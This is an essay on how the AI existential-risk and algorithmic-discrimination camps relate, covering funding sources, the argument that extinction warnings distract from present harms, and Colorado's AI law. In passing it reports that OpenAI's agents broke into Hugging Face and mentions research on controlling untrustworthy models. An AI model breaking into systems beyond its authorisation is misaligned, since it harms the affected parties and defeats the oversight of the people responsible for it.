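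In June, a draft federal bill proposed the kind of trade that Loi and colleagues might have predicted. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) identifies its sponsors as Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that the draft would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours. According to Roll Call, a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. This is weak evidence against Loi and colleagues, because the group objected to how little the draft did about those dangers and might have accepted one that did more.

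Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act is more limited, so it gives people worried about catastrophe and people worried about discrimination less to fear in common. As Broadband Breakfast describes it, states could not put new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing or incident reporting, but they could still enforce general law and regulate companies that use AI, including employers. This would hurt people worried about catastrophe more, because they would lose the chance to win stronger audits state by state. Most bias laws would survive unless courts read "developer" broadly.

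In November 2026 Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would let state laws stand if they protect people more than the federal law does. Someone would have to decide which law is more protective, and a frontier-safety group and a bias campaigner might well disagree if, for example, the federal law required two confidential audits a year and a state required one with published results. Industry still wants a single national rulebook, though Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that technology companies have lost on this issue in the Senate and in Connecticut. By early December Congress had passed no general block on state laws, and Democrats will control the House from January.

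### Encode

Encode has moved further between the camps than any other organisation. Sneha Revanur founded it as Encode Justice in 2020, when she was 15, to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments. She was motivated partly by ProPublica's findings on COMPAS. Voters rejected the measure that November. The bail-bond industry, which would have lost its business, paid for much of the campaign against the measure, so even opposition to biased risk scores could serve corporate interests.

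Encode later took on catastrophic risk as well. In 2024 it co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans and outside audits for models costing more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because its requirements depended on a model's size and cost, not on whether anyone was using the model for critical decisions. In 2025 Encode co-sponsored a milder successor, SB 53, which became law. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to undergo outside audits.

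Critics of SB 1047, among them the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, said the bill would hurt academic research and openly released models. OpenAI objected to Encode itself, and subpoenaed the group after it filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block OpenAI's restructuring. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the brief raised questions about who was funding Encode. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, denied that Musk was funding it and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate a supporter of SB 53.

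A supporter of Encode's original campaign could instead object that these laws do little for a defendant with a wrong risk score. SB 53's whistleblower protections, for example, cover staff at frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the act. An employee who discovers that a hiring model rejects women would have to rely on California's older, general whistleblower law.

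## Who funds work on existential risk and on algorithmic discrimination

Jason Kwon wanted to know who was funding Encode. Since 2023 critics have asked the same about existential-risk groups, and many have concluded that AI companies are. Whether they are right depends on what counts as company money. It could include a company's grants to outside groups, the salaries it pays its own safety researchers, or donations from people who got rich from technology. A donor or an employee can also own shares in an AI company, and those shares may lose value if the groups they support achieve their goals.

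### Company grants and company payrolls

AI companies have directly given outside researchers relatively little money to work on extinction risk. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an AI Safety Fund of a little over $10 million, some of it from philanthropists. That December OpenAI offered another $10 million for research on controlling superhuman systems. By comparison, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024.

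Anthropic made much larger gifts in 2026, but mostly for other purposes. It promised $200 million to study and soften AI's effects on workers. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports another $150 million for Claude Corps, which places early-career workers at nonprofits to help them use AI, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) said governments should do their own research on AI's harms rather than leave it to the companies. This is the familiar complaint about conflicts of interest, applied here to company-funded research on a present harm. Anthropic's $40 million gift to Public First Action, which advocates AI safeguards, was political spending.

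Some groups that study frontier models take company money. OpenAI paid the research group Epoch AI to build FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems for testing models. Epoch did not disclose the funding until December 2024, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about it. The funding did not make the problems easier, but OpenAI had access to most of them and reported its own scores on the test.

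The critics' claim is true by definition of safety researchers inside the companies, since OpenAI, for example, pays its own. The sums are hard to find. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a team working on superintelligence a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but it dissolved the team ten months later. Loi and colleagues inspected job advertisements from OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2025 and thought that substantial resources were going to speculative scenarios, with fewer openings for research on effects on society. Job advertisements don't show whom a company already employs, though. Google also paid the staff of its ethical AI team. Gebru still criticised language models while she worked there, but Google could end her job.

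### The Facebook fortune

Most outside money for work on existential risk comes from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and left it in 2008, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving had given away by September 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Coefficient was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The couple also have a foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. The same grant can therefore appear under three names, so anyone adding up totals has to avoid counting it more than once.

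Loi and colleagues cite a figure of $336 million for AI safety spending by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), from a 2023 tally that is far out of date. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $351 million for 2025 and more than $1 billion expected for 2026, including $352 million committed in August. The largest grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research under Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy models under control, was recommended for more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI for $68 million over three.

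AlgorithmWatch is right that work on existential risk has outsized resources, even more so now than when it made the claim. But "corporate-funded" is the wrong description, because Meta (formerly Facebook) does not decide what Coefficient funds.

Little of the money goes to work on bias. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that Tuna thinks bias and job disruption deserve attention, but Coefficient will keep most of its AI work on what it considers the biggest dangers, such as an autonomous system that designs a deadly pathogen. It also funds some work on nearer-term effects. ASU's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a $10–30 million funding call on how AI will affect health and wellbeing in poorer countries. The top of that range is about 3% of the 2026 safety budget.

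### Skype, Tesla and a joke cryptocurrency

The Future of Life Institute has had two famous donors. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in January 2015 for research on keeping AI beneficial. He was running car and rocket companies then, but the gift now looks like AI industry money because he helped found OpenAI that December and started xAI in 2023. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and doesn't run an AI company, gave the institute a large amount of the memecoin Shiba Inu. Politico reported in 2024 that his gift was worth about $665 million, more than sixty times what Musk gave.

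Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, co-founded the institute. He makes grants mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributed about $34 million in 2025. He also led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and had earlier invested in DeepMind. Yet he signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause that would have applied to Anthropic, which he partly owned.

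The most complicated case is FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. In 2022 it invested about $500 million in Anthropic while its charitable arm, the Future Fund, was making grants for work on catastrophic risk. For most of that year, this made it both a leading donor to AI safety and one of Anthropic's largest investors. The arrangement ended because Bankman-Fried's fraud brought down FTX that November, not because anyone in the field had objected to it. A jury later convicted him. In 2024 the bankruptcy estate sold the Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying creditors. The estate also pursued the grants, including $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety had received.

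### Moskovitz's Anthropic shares

Moskovitz and Tuna also invested in Anthropic's 2021 round, and Moskovitz attended its board meetings without a vote. In early 2025 they moved the stake, then worth an estimated $500 million, into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling it. A spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, according to the New York Times story excerpted in Matrice Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). Giving up billions of dollars is good evidence that personal profit isn't driving the couple's grants. But unless the nonprofit is identified, outsiders can't tell whether it still holds the shares or which groups will get the proceeds.

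On the day Anthropic went public, Moskovitz told the Times that the company "and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing". Someone trying to protect an investment would be unlikely to say that.

Other ties are personal. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". But after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help analyse what had happened. Redwood depends on a funder whose main donors had backed OpenAI's closest rival. Nothing suggests that this influenced Redwood's findings, though someone investigating a bank would normally have to declare a connection like this.

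### What the November 2026 flotation changed

Until 2026, the claim that AI companies pay for existential-risk work was mostly wrong. Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November could make it partly right, because the company has committed a large amount of its stock to charity.

The largest block of shares belongs to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares into it, which made up 5% of the company and were worth about $74 billion when Canelakes wrote on 23 November. The fund is a wholly owned subsidiary, so its grants will be company money. It has not announced a timetable for them.

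About half of Anthropic's employees have joined a programme in which the company matches the shares they pledge to charity, three for one for longer-serving staff and one for one for newer staff. If a longer-serving engineer pledges 1,000 shares at $87.64, the closing price on 23 November, she gives $87,640 and Anthropic adds $262,920, or three-quarters of the total. For the whole programme, Canelakes reports estimates of $23 billion in pledges and $53 billion in matching shares, at a price of $95, which puts Anthropic's share at about 70%. In *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg found that the figures for prospective investors list the company's contribution as an expense.

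Anthropic's seven founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their own shares. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued their holdings at about $99 billion in October. At the IPO price, the pledged shares alone were worth $112 billion. The company's lawyers called the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Honoring the pledges wouldn't end the founders' control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the founders own holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no claim on profits. An outside trust elects the majority of the board.

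Little of this has reached a charity so far. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027. Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety, since these donors also favour malaria nets and animal welfare. The fund, the pledges and the matches together were worth about $144 billion on 23 November. Even one per cent of that would be $1.44 billion, about what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in all of 2026, though the donors may take years to spend it.

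Groups that test AI companies have to decide whether to accept money from them or their employees. METR told Transformer, for the article *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, that it takes nothing from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It said it is stricter in practice and has turned donations down. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published no policy on gifts from the companies' employees. A policy of refusing such money is harder to enforce when a gift passes through an intermediary. Coefficient now invites donors with more than $250,000 a year to join its funds, so a group that would refuse a donation from an Anthropic engineer might receive the same money as a Coefficient grant.

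Transformer has a stake in the matter as well, as it discloses, because Coefficient is its main funder.

### Fellows in Congress

The funding of existential-risk work became a political issue in October 2023, when Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was financing the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon paid the salaries of technology fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, some of them in offices that were shaping AI rules. Critics told Politico that the funded fellows were steering legislators' attention towards distant catastrophes and away from harms such as bias. Open Philanthropy replied that it didn't choose or place the fellows, and Horizon denied pushing a policy agenda.

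In December 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had given the RAND Corporation, a research institute, more than $15 million that year, and that RAND staff had helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND said its experts had helped because officials asked them to. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. It also had a section on equity and civil rights, covering tenant screening, hiring and criminal justice, so whatever influence RAND had did not prevent the order from addressing discrimination.

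Loi and colleagues give the example of Max Katz, whom an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. The following year, Heinrich became one of the four senators who led the Senate's work on AI. Katz may well have changed what Heinrich thought about AI, but he cannot be the reason Heinrich was chosen to lead on it, because Heinrich had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, three years before Katz arrived.

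Berger of Open Philanthropy said in 2024 that without its grantees "policymakers would have been slower to act", according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. So both the funder and its critics think the grants influenced policymakers.

Another Politico story that December reported that the American Association for the Advancement of Science had used money from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia to fund AI fellows in Senate offices. "Corporate-funded" describes this programme much better than it describes Horizon, and the programme had no special connection with extinction risk.

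### Who pays for work on discrimination

Private foundations pay for most of the work on algorithmic discrimination. When Gebru started DAIR in December 2021, the Washington Post reported $3.7 million in funding from the Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, which plans to spend $500 million over five years. That averages $100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026, and it has to cover democracy, education, culture, work and security. The comparison leaves out the foundations' other grants and the general budgets of organisations like the NAACP, but these would have to be very large to close the gap.

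Much of this money comes from technology as well, so if a technology fortune is enough to discredit a cause, it also discredits work on discrimination. Pierre Omidyar founded eBay, Mitch Kapor founded the software company Lotus, and David Packard co-founded Hewlett-Packard. The Mozilla Foundation, another member of Humanity AI, owns a browser company that gets most of its income from Google. Any foundation that keeps its endowment in broad American share funds also owns a little of Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia.

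Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn and was among OpenAI's first donors, is a closer parallel to Moskovitz. In 2017 he and Omidyar Network each gave $10 million to a $27 million fund, based at Harvard and MIT, for the ethics and governance of AI. Hoffman joined Microsoft's board that year and later OpenAI's.

Companies also often supported AI ethics work directly in its early years. Microsoft helped start the research institute Data & Society in 2014. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft set up the Partnership on AI in 2016. The digital rights group Access Now left the partnership four years later, saying it had seen no sign that it changed its members' behaviour. Facebook gave the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million in 2019 for an institute of AI ethics. The two founders of AI Now worked at Google and Microsoft when they started it.

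In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla tried to measure how far technology companies' money reached into academia. They looked up computer scientists at four leading North American universities, and more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. They compared this with the tobacco industry's support for friendly medical research. The comparison identifies a way companies could influence scholars, but the count can't show that they did, because it doesn't compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote.

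Civil-rights organisations take company gifts too. In June 2020, after the police murder of George Floyd, Microsoft gave the Leadership Conference $250,000. Amazon divided $10 million among groups that included the NAACP and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Amazon was then selling face recognition to police departments, and the ACLU, which had been campaigning against those sales for two years, kept doing so after the gift.

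After Google forced Gebru out, the scholar Luke Stark declined a $60,000 Google research award, and Black in AI and Queer in AI stopped taking Google's sponsorship.

Loi and colleagues see effective altruism's ideas, staff and money spreading into European philanthropy, citing a 2023 landscape review by the European AI & Society Fund. The fund pools foundations' money for groups that work on AI and rights, so it competes with the donors it described. Its review may still be accurate, but it calls for the same caution as Transformer's reporting on Coefficient.

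| Organisation | Main funders | Company money or shares | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Moskovitz and Tuna | Couple moved their Anthropic shares to an unnamed nonprofit in 2025 | Smith; Matrice Jacobine |
| Future of Life Institute | Buterin; earlier, Musk | Musk now runs an AI company | Politico |
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | Accepts money from AI companies | Coefficient Giving; Transformer |
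| METR | Philanthropic donors | Refuses money from AI companies and their executives | Transformer |
| DAIR | Ford, MacArthur and other foundations | No AI company among its first funders | Washington Post |
| Leadership Conference | Foundations and member organisations | $250,000 from Microsoft in 2020 | Microsoft |

### What the money explains

Funding helps explain why some work grows and who gets heard, but it has no bearing on whether warnings about existential risk are true. Redwood and Epoch AI are expanding because Coefficient asked them to think bigger, while a bias auditor with equally good plans has no donor of that size to approach. Funding affects who gets heard because a senator's office will take advice from a fellow who already works there. Coefficient admits that it holds "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety and has asked other donors to correct its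 blind spots.

Funders can also shape a field by what they decline to fund. Transformer reports that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Outsiders can't tell from a refusal alone whether the funder is protecting Anthropic or thinks that street protests don't work. Moskovitz's call for a slowdown is evidence against the first explanation. So is Project Tailwind, through which Coefficient pays people to start safety organisations and hopes to attract staff away from the AI companies. Published reasons for rejecting applications would be better evidence than either.

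Shared donors and friends do not guarantee loyalty either. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes prominent safety researchers breaking with the company as it prepared to go public. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day Anthropic went public, more than 100 people, including Jacob Coxon, protested outside its headquarters.

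Those researchers broke with Anthropic before most of its employees could donate anything. According to Canelakes's figures, each $1 rise in Anthropic's share price adds about $1.6 billion to the combined total of the fund, pledges and matches. If a campaign for a pause succeeded and the price fell by $10, possible donations would fall by about $16 billion, some of which the campaigners might have been counting on.

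## Whether existential-risk warnings draw attention away from discrimination

A donor who pays for work on extinction has not necessarily taken anything from work on discrimination. The distraction claim is that attention to existential risk reduces the attention, money or law devoted to present harms, so it needs evidence of a loss as well as of a gain elsewhere. People who make the claim may be thinking of the public, the press, donors or governments, and different evidence would support each version:

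- Public concern: people who read extinction warnings worry less about bias than similar people who don't.
- Press coverage: newspapers run fewer stories about discrimination than they would have run without the warnings.
- Money: funders shrink their programmes on discrimination to pay for work on extinction.
- Government agendas: officials drop, delay or weaken rules on discrimination because catastrophe occupies them.

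Public concern has the best evidence, because researchers can run experiments on it. Government agendas matter most to a rejected job applicant.

### Five headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three experiments for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples by gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

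Some participants read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI's existential risks. Others read five about its immediate risks or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes (February and June), the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years, and their impact if they happened (May and June). The extinction headlines changed the ratings as follows:

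| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
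| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of those would look statistically significant by chance even if no headline changed anybody's mind.

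The only row that suggests distraction is from May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed the significance threshold after adjustment. The drop didn't recur in June, when the sample was larger and people rated every statement about immediate harm instead of one picked at random. The June estimate was a rise of 0.11, and its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.29, so the true effect probably lay between a fall of 0.18 and a rise of 0.40. A large distraction effect is therefore unlikely, though a small one is still possible.

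Participants also thought AI was more able, and more likely, to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Bias, misinformation and job losses remained among their most pressing concerns even after they read about extinction.

Participants read five headlines, far fewer than a newspaper reader has seen since 2023, and years of coverage could have a bigger effect or none. They came from Prolific, an online panel, so they may differ from the general public. "Immediate risks" included misinformation and jobs as well as bias, so a rise in worry about jobs could have hidden a fall in worry about discrimination. The surveys took place two years before the break-in at Hugging Face, and people who read the same headlines now might react differently.

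The experiments are least informative where attention is scarce. Participants can rate extinction higher without rating bias lower, but a Senate committee with time for four hearings has to choose their subjects. It could spend all four on superintelligence even if the public cared as much about bias as ever.

### Stories, searches and grants

Press coverage is hard to judge because ChatGPT increased coverage of everything to do with AI. Suppose a newspaper runs 1,000 stories about AI in one year, 200 of them about bias, and two years later runs 5,000, with 500 about bias. The number of stories about bias has more than doubled, but their share has fallen from 20% to 10%. A critic of extinction warnings can cite the share and an opponent can cite the number, but neither figure shows whether the paper would have run 800 stories about bias without those warnings.

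Swoboda and colleagues rely on a December 2023 analysis by the blogger Erich Grunewald. He found from Google search trends that interest in AI ethics and related harms had grown or held steady while attention to extinction risk rose. Searches show what readers are curious about, not what editors choose to cover, and the analysis is three years old.

The warnings also gave their critics something to reply to. In June 2023 *Nature* urged people in an editorial to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *Big bang, low bar*, which defends taking the danger seriously, the Washington Post published an article a week later quoting critics who thought the claims "sound closer to a religion than research". Without the extinction statement, *Nature* would have had less reason to write about present harms that month.

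Existential-risk work receives far more money than work on bias, but it diverts money only if its donors would otherwise have paid for work on bias. Little suggests that Moskovitz and Tuna would have. The foundations behind Humanity AI announced it more than two years after the extinction statement, so the warnings had not deterred them.

The claim that existential-risk warnings draw people away from work on discrimination is easier to believe. Bristow and colleagues report complaints that the existential-risk movement has been better at recruiting college students and at getting sympathetic people into influential jobs. A graduate who spends five years on alignment can't spend them auditing tenant-screening software. How much work on discrimination is lost depends on what those graduates would have done instead, since some would have gone into other fields, such as finance.

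### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues tried to turn the distraction claim into an argument that somebody could check. Their first premise is that discussion of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives come to dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
- Companies frame public discussion around future risks.
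- Political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on future AI.

The second premise is that if the discussion has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so a critic has to reject at least one of them.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each claimed effect of existential-risk warnings exists, whether the warnings cause it and whether it would distract anybody. They find no sign that the warnings drove investment, and they attribute executives' prominence to the power and money executives already had. They add that tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their industries, usually by playing down risks.

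Some people doubt that companies consistently steer discussion towards future risks. In February 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. That July, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to keep employees from telling regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted to promote discussion of AI's dangers would be unlikely to impose the alleged restrictions. The Gemini example is weaker evidence because the pictures had already embarrassed Google publicly. Companies face less pressure to discuss a hiring model's mistakes, because few people see them.

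People who doubt that existential-risk warnings draw attention away from discrimination point out that Governor Newsom signed several California bills against deepfakes in September 2024 and vetoed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risk from AI. Biden's executive order also covered bias, fraud and job losses.

They also reject the second premise, because attention isn't always zero-sum and a warning about extinction can make people look harder at AI in general. But they concede some trade-offs exist. For example, a developer worried about bias might put its effort into cleaning the training data, which might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

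Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument lacks empirical support. This is right about large effects, but they nearly concede the argument if "distracts" means that the warnings ever take anything away from work on discrimination. They also reconstruct the argument so that critics must defend all four effects together. Someone who complains only about government agendas can drop the claims about investment and corporate messaging without weakening that complaint.

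Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which would suffer if the distraction claim were widely believed. He also has a post at KU Leuven, as do Torben Swoboda, Lode Lauwaert, Andrew Rebera and Ann-Katrien Oimann. Swoboda is also at Vlerick Business School, and Rebera and Oimann are at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. Bartlomiej Chomanski teaches in Poznań. Carina Prunkl, at Utrecht, argued against sorting people into near-term and long-term camps in an earlier paper with Whittlestone. Uuk's job is a reason to check which examples the group chose. Most of its political examples are American, while the critics' best ones are British.

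### Bletchley Park

The British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Deepak P. notes that 28 countries took part, along with Musk and Altman. The programme concentrated on frontier models, and mainly on the dangers that people would misuse them, for example to make biological weapons, and that developers would lose control of them. Ordinary hiring tools were outside its scope because they aren't frontier models.

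Just before the summit, more than 100 organisations and campaigners told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in an open letter that the event was a "missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and the campaign group Connected by Data coordinated the letter, and Amnesty International signed it. The signatories objected that the government had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI. They gave the examples of a worker fired by an algorithm and a loan applicant profiled by identity or postcode.

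One discussion at the summit did cover bias, and the countries' joint declaration mentioned the need to mitigate it. Deepak P. finds the same pattern in official papers from those months. For example, 29 countries signed a declaration in New Delhi that December that opened with human rights, dignity and privacy, but he sees hardly any practical steps towards them in the governments' AI safety plans. He also points out that researchers had been running conferences on fairness and accountability since 2018, while the new programmes came from governments and companies with little academic involvement.

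Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international summit naturally focuses on global dangers, as climate summits prioritize global warming over habitat loss. The comparison is only partly convincing. Vendors sell the same hiring software in many countries, so discrimination also crosses borders, and the government could have invited more of the people affected without changing the summit's subject.

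The Bletchley summit is evidence of distraction, but it was a two-day meeting that made no law. Other politicians quickly objected to its emphasis on existential risk. US Vice-President Kamala Harris, in London for the summit, asked in a speech whether the threat is not existential for an old man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes a House of Lords view that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though catastrophe could not be ruled out.

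Deepak P. also sees an influence on the EU's AI Act. The 2021 draft used "safety" mostly to mean the safety of people, alongside their health and fundamental rights. In a December 2023 press release, the European Parliament said the deal would ensure that AI "is safe, respects fundamental rights and democracy". He takes this to mean that the safety of the AI had displaced the safety of people. The press release is weak evidence for that, particularly since the same sentence mentions fundamental rights. The final act kept the draft's duties for hiring and credit systems.

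### From safety to security

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, criticised the decision to leave bias out.

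This change fits the distraction claim better than Bletchley does, because a government said its experts would set bias aside for graver dangers. But ministers emphasised national security and crime rather than extinction, and crimes such as fraud and child abuse are present harms. Politics may have contributed. The new Trump administration was attacking work on bias and moderation of online speech, and that same week Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on inclusive AI at a summit in Paris.

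The change also didn't take away any rights. The institute tests models and has no power over employers. A British applicant rejected by a biased tool can still sue under the Equality Act. The loss is in expertise, because the institute can get access to frontier models that outside bias researchers can't.

### Colorado, 2024 to 2026

Colorado legislators weakened a law against algorithmic discrimination, and supporters of the change gave their reasons in public. The law, the AI Act, passed in May 2024 by 41 votes to 22 in the state House and 28 to 7 in the Senate. It covered systems that make important decisions in areas such as hiring, lending and medical care. TSS Colorado's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* lists the main duties. Developers had to tell their customers how they had trained a system, document its risks of discrimination, and inform the attorney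 general if they discovered a significant one. Organisations that used the system had to manage those risks, review the system every year, tell people when AI was making the decision, and let them appeal.

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat and former technology entrepreneur, signed the bill but worried that differing state laws would hold back the industry. According to Littler's *Colorado’s Landmark AI Legislation Would Create Significant Compliance Burden* (2024), he also objected that the law judged companies by negligence instead of targeting intentional discrimination. The attorney general's office, however, testified that the bill had too few guardrails.

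Business groups wanted changes to Colorado's AI bill from the start. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reports that the Consumer Technology Association asked Governor Polis to reject it. A week after he signed it, 16 organisations sent him a letter, AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024). The signatories included lenders, payment companies, hospitals and the technology lobbies TechNet and Chamber of Progress. They wrote that the law would drive away investment, that existing discrimination law already protected people, and that Colorado would stand alone because a matching bill in Connecticut had failed. Polis, the attorney general and the bill's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, then promised to revise the law.

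A first attempt failed in spring 2025. That August, consumer groups, unions and part of the technology industry reached a tentative deal, which collapsed overnight. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that the parties disagreed mainly about how far developers and users of a system should be liable for discrimination. Rodriguez told the Senate that "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability". The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said only that the deal "fell short" (Alamosa Citizen, *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state’s AI law*). Legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026.

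Polis then convened a working group of business, labour and legal representatives. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Colorado Legislature Repeals and Replaces Colorado AI Act* (2026), the group released a new framework on 17 March 2026. Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April, arguing that the act was unconstitutionally vague (KUNC, *Colorado’s AI compromise would drop requirement*, 2026). The Justice Department (2026) joined the lawsuit later that month. It argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities between races or sexes while exempting systems designed to increase diversity. One of its officials accused the state of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". The lawsuit may have hurried the legislators, but it was filed too late to have influenced the framework on which they based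 the new bill.

Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, after votes of 57 to 6 and 34 to 1. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), it removed the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, along with requirements for risk-management programmes, impact assessments, and reports to the attorney general. The law still requires, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), that from 1 January 2027 people receive notice when they are dealing with an automated decision-making system and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, a plain description of the system's role. They can also correct false data and ask a human to reconsider the decision. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before taking action.

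In the earlier hiring example, the employer's model passed far fewer women than equally qualified men. Under the 2024 act, an annual review should have revealed the gap even if nobody complained. Under the new law, a rejected woman learns that a model contributed to her rejection. If it marked her down for a career break, she has nothing to correct, because the break is real. Her notice won't show how many other women the model rejected. She can still sue under older discrimination law, but she has to find the pattern herself.

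Several rights groups accepted this bargain. The hearing record in the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026) lists the ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition in support, while Consumer Reports and Data & Society asked for amendments. An alliance of unions and consumer groups told The Colorado Sun (2026) that the bill was "a good first step". Javier Mabrey, a Democratic legislator, voted for it but said it did "nowhere near enough".

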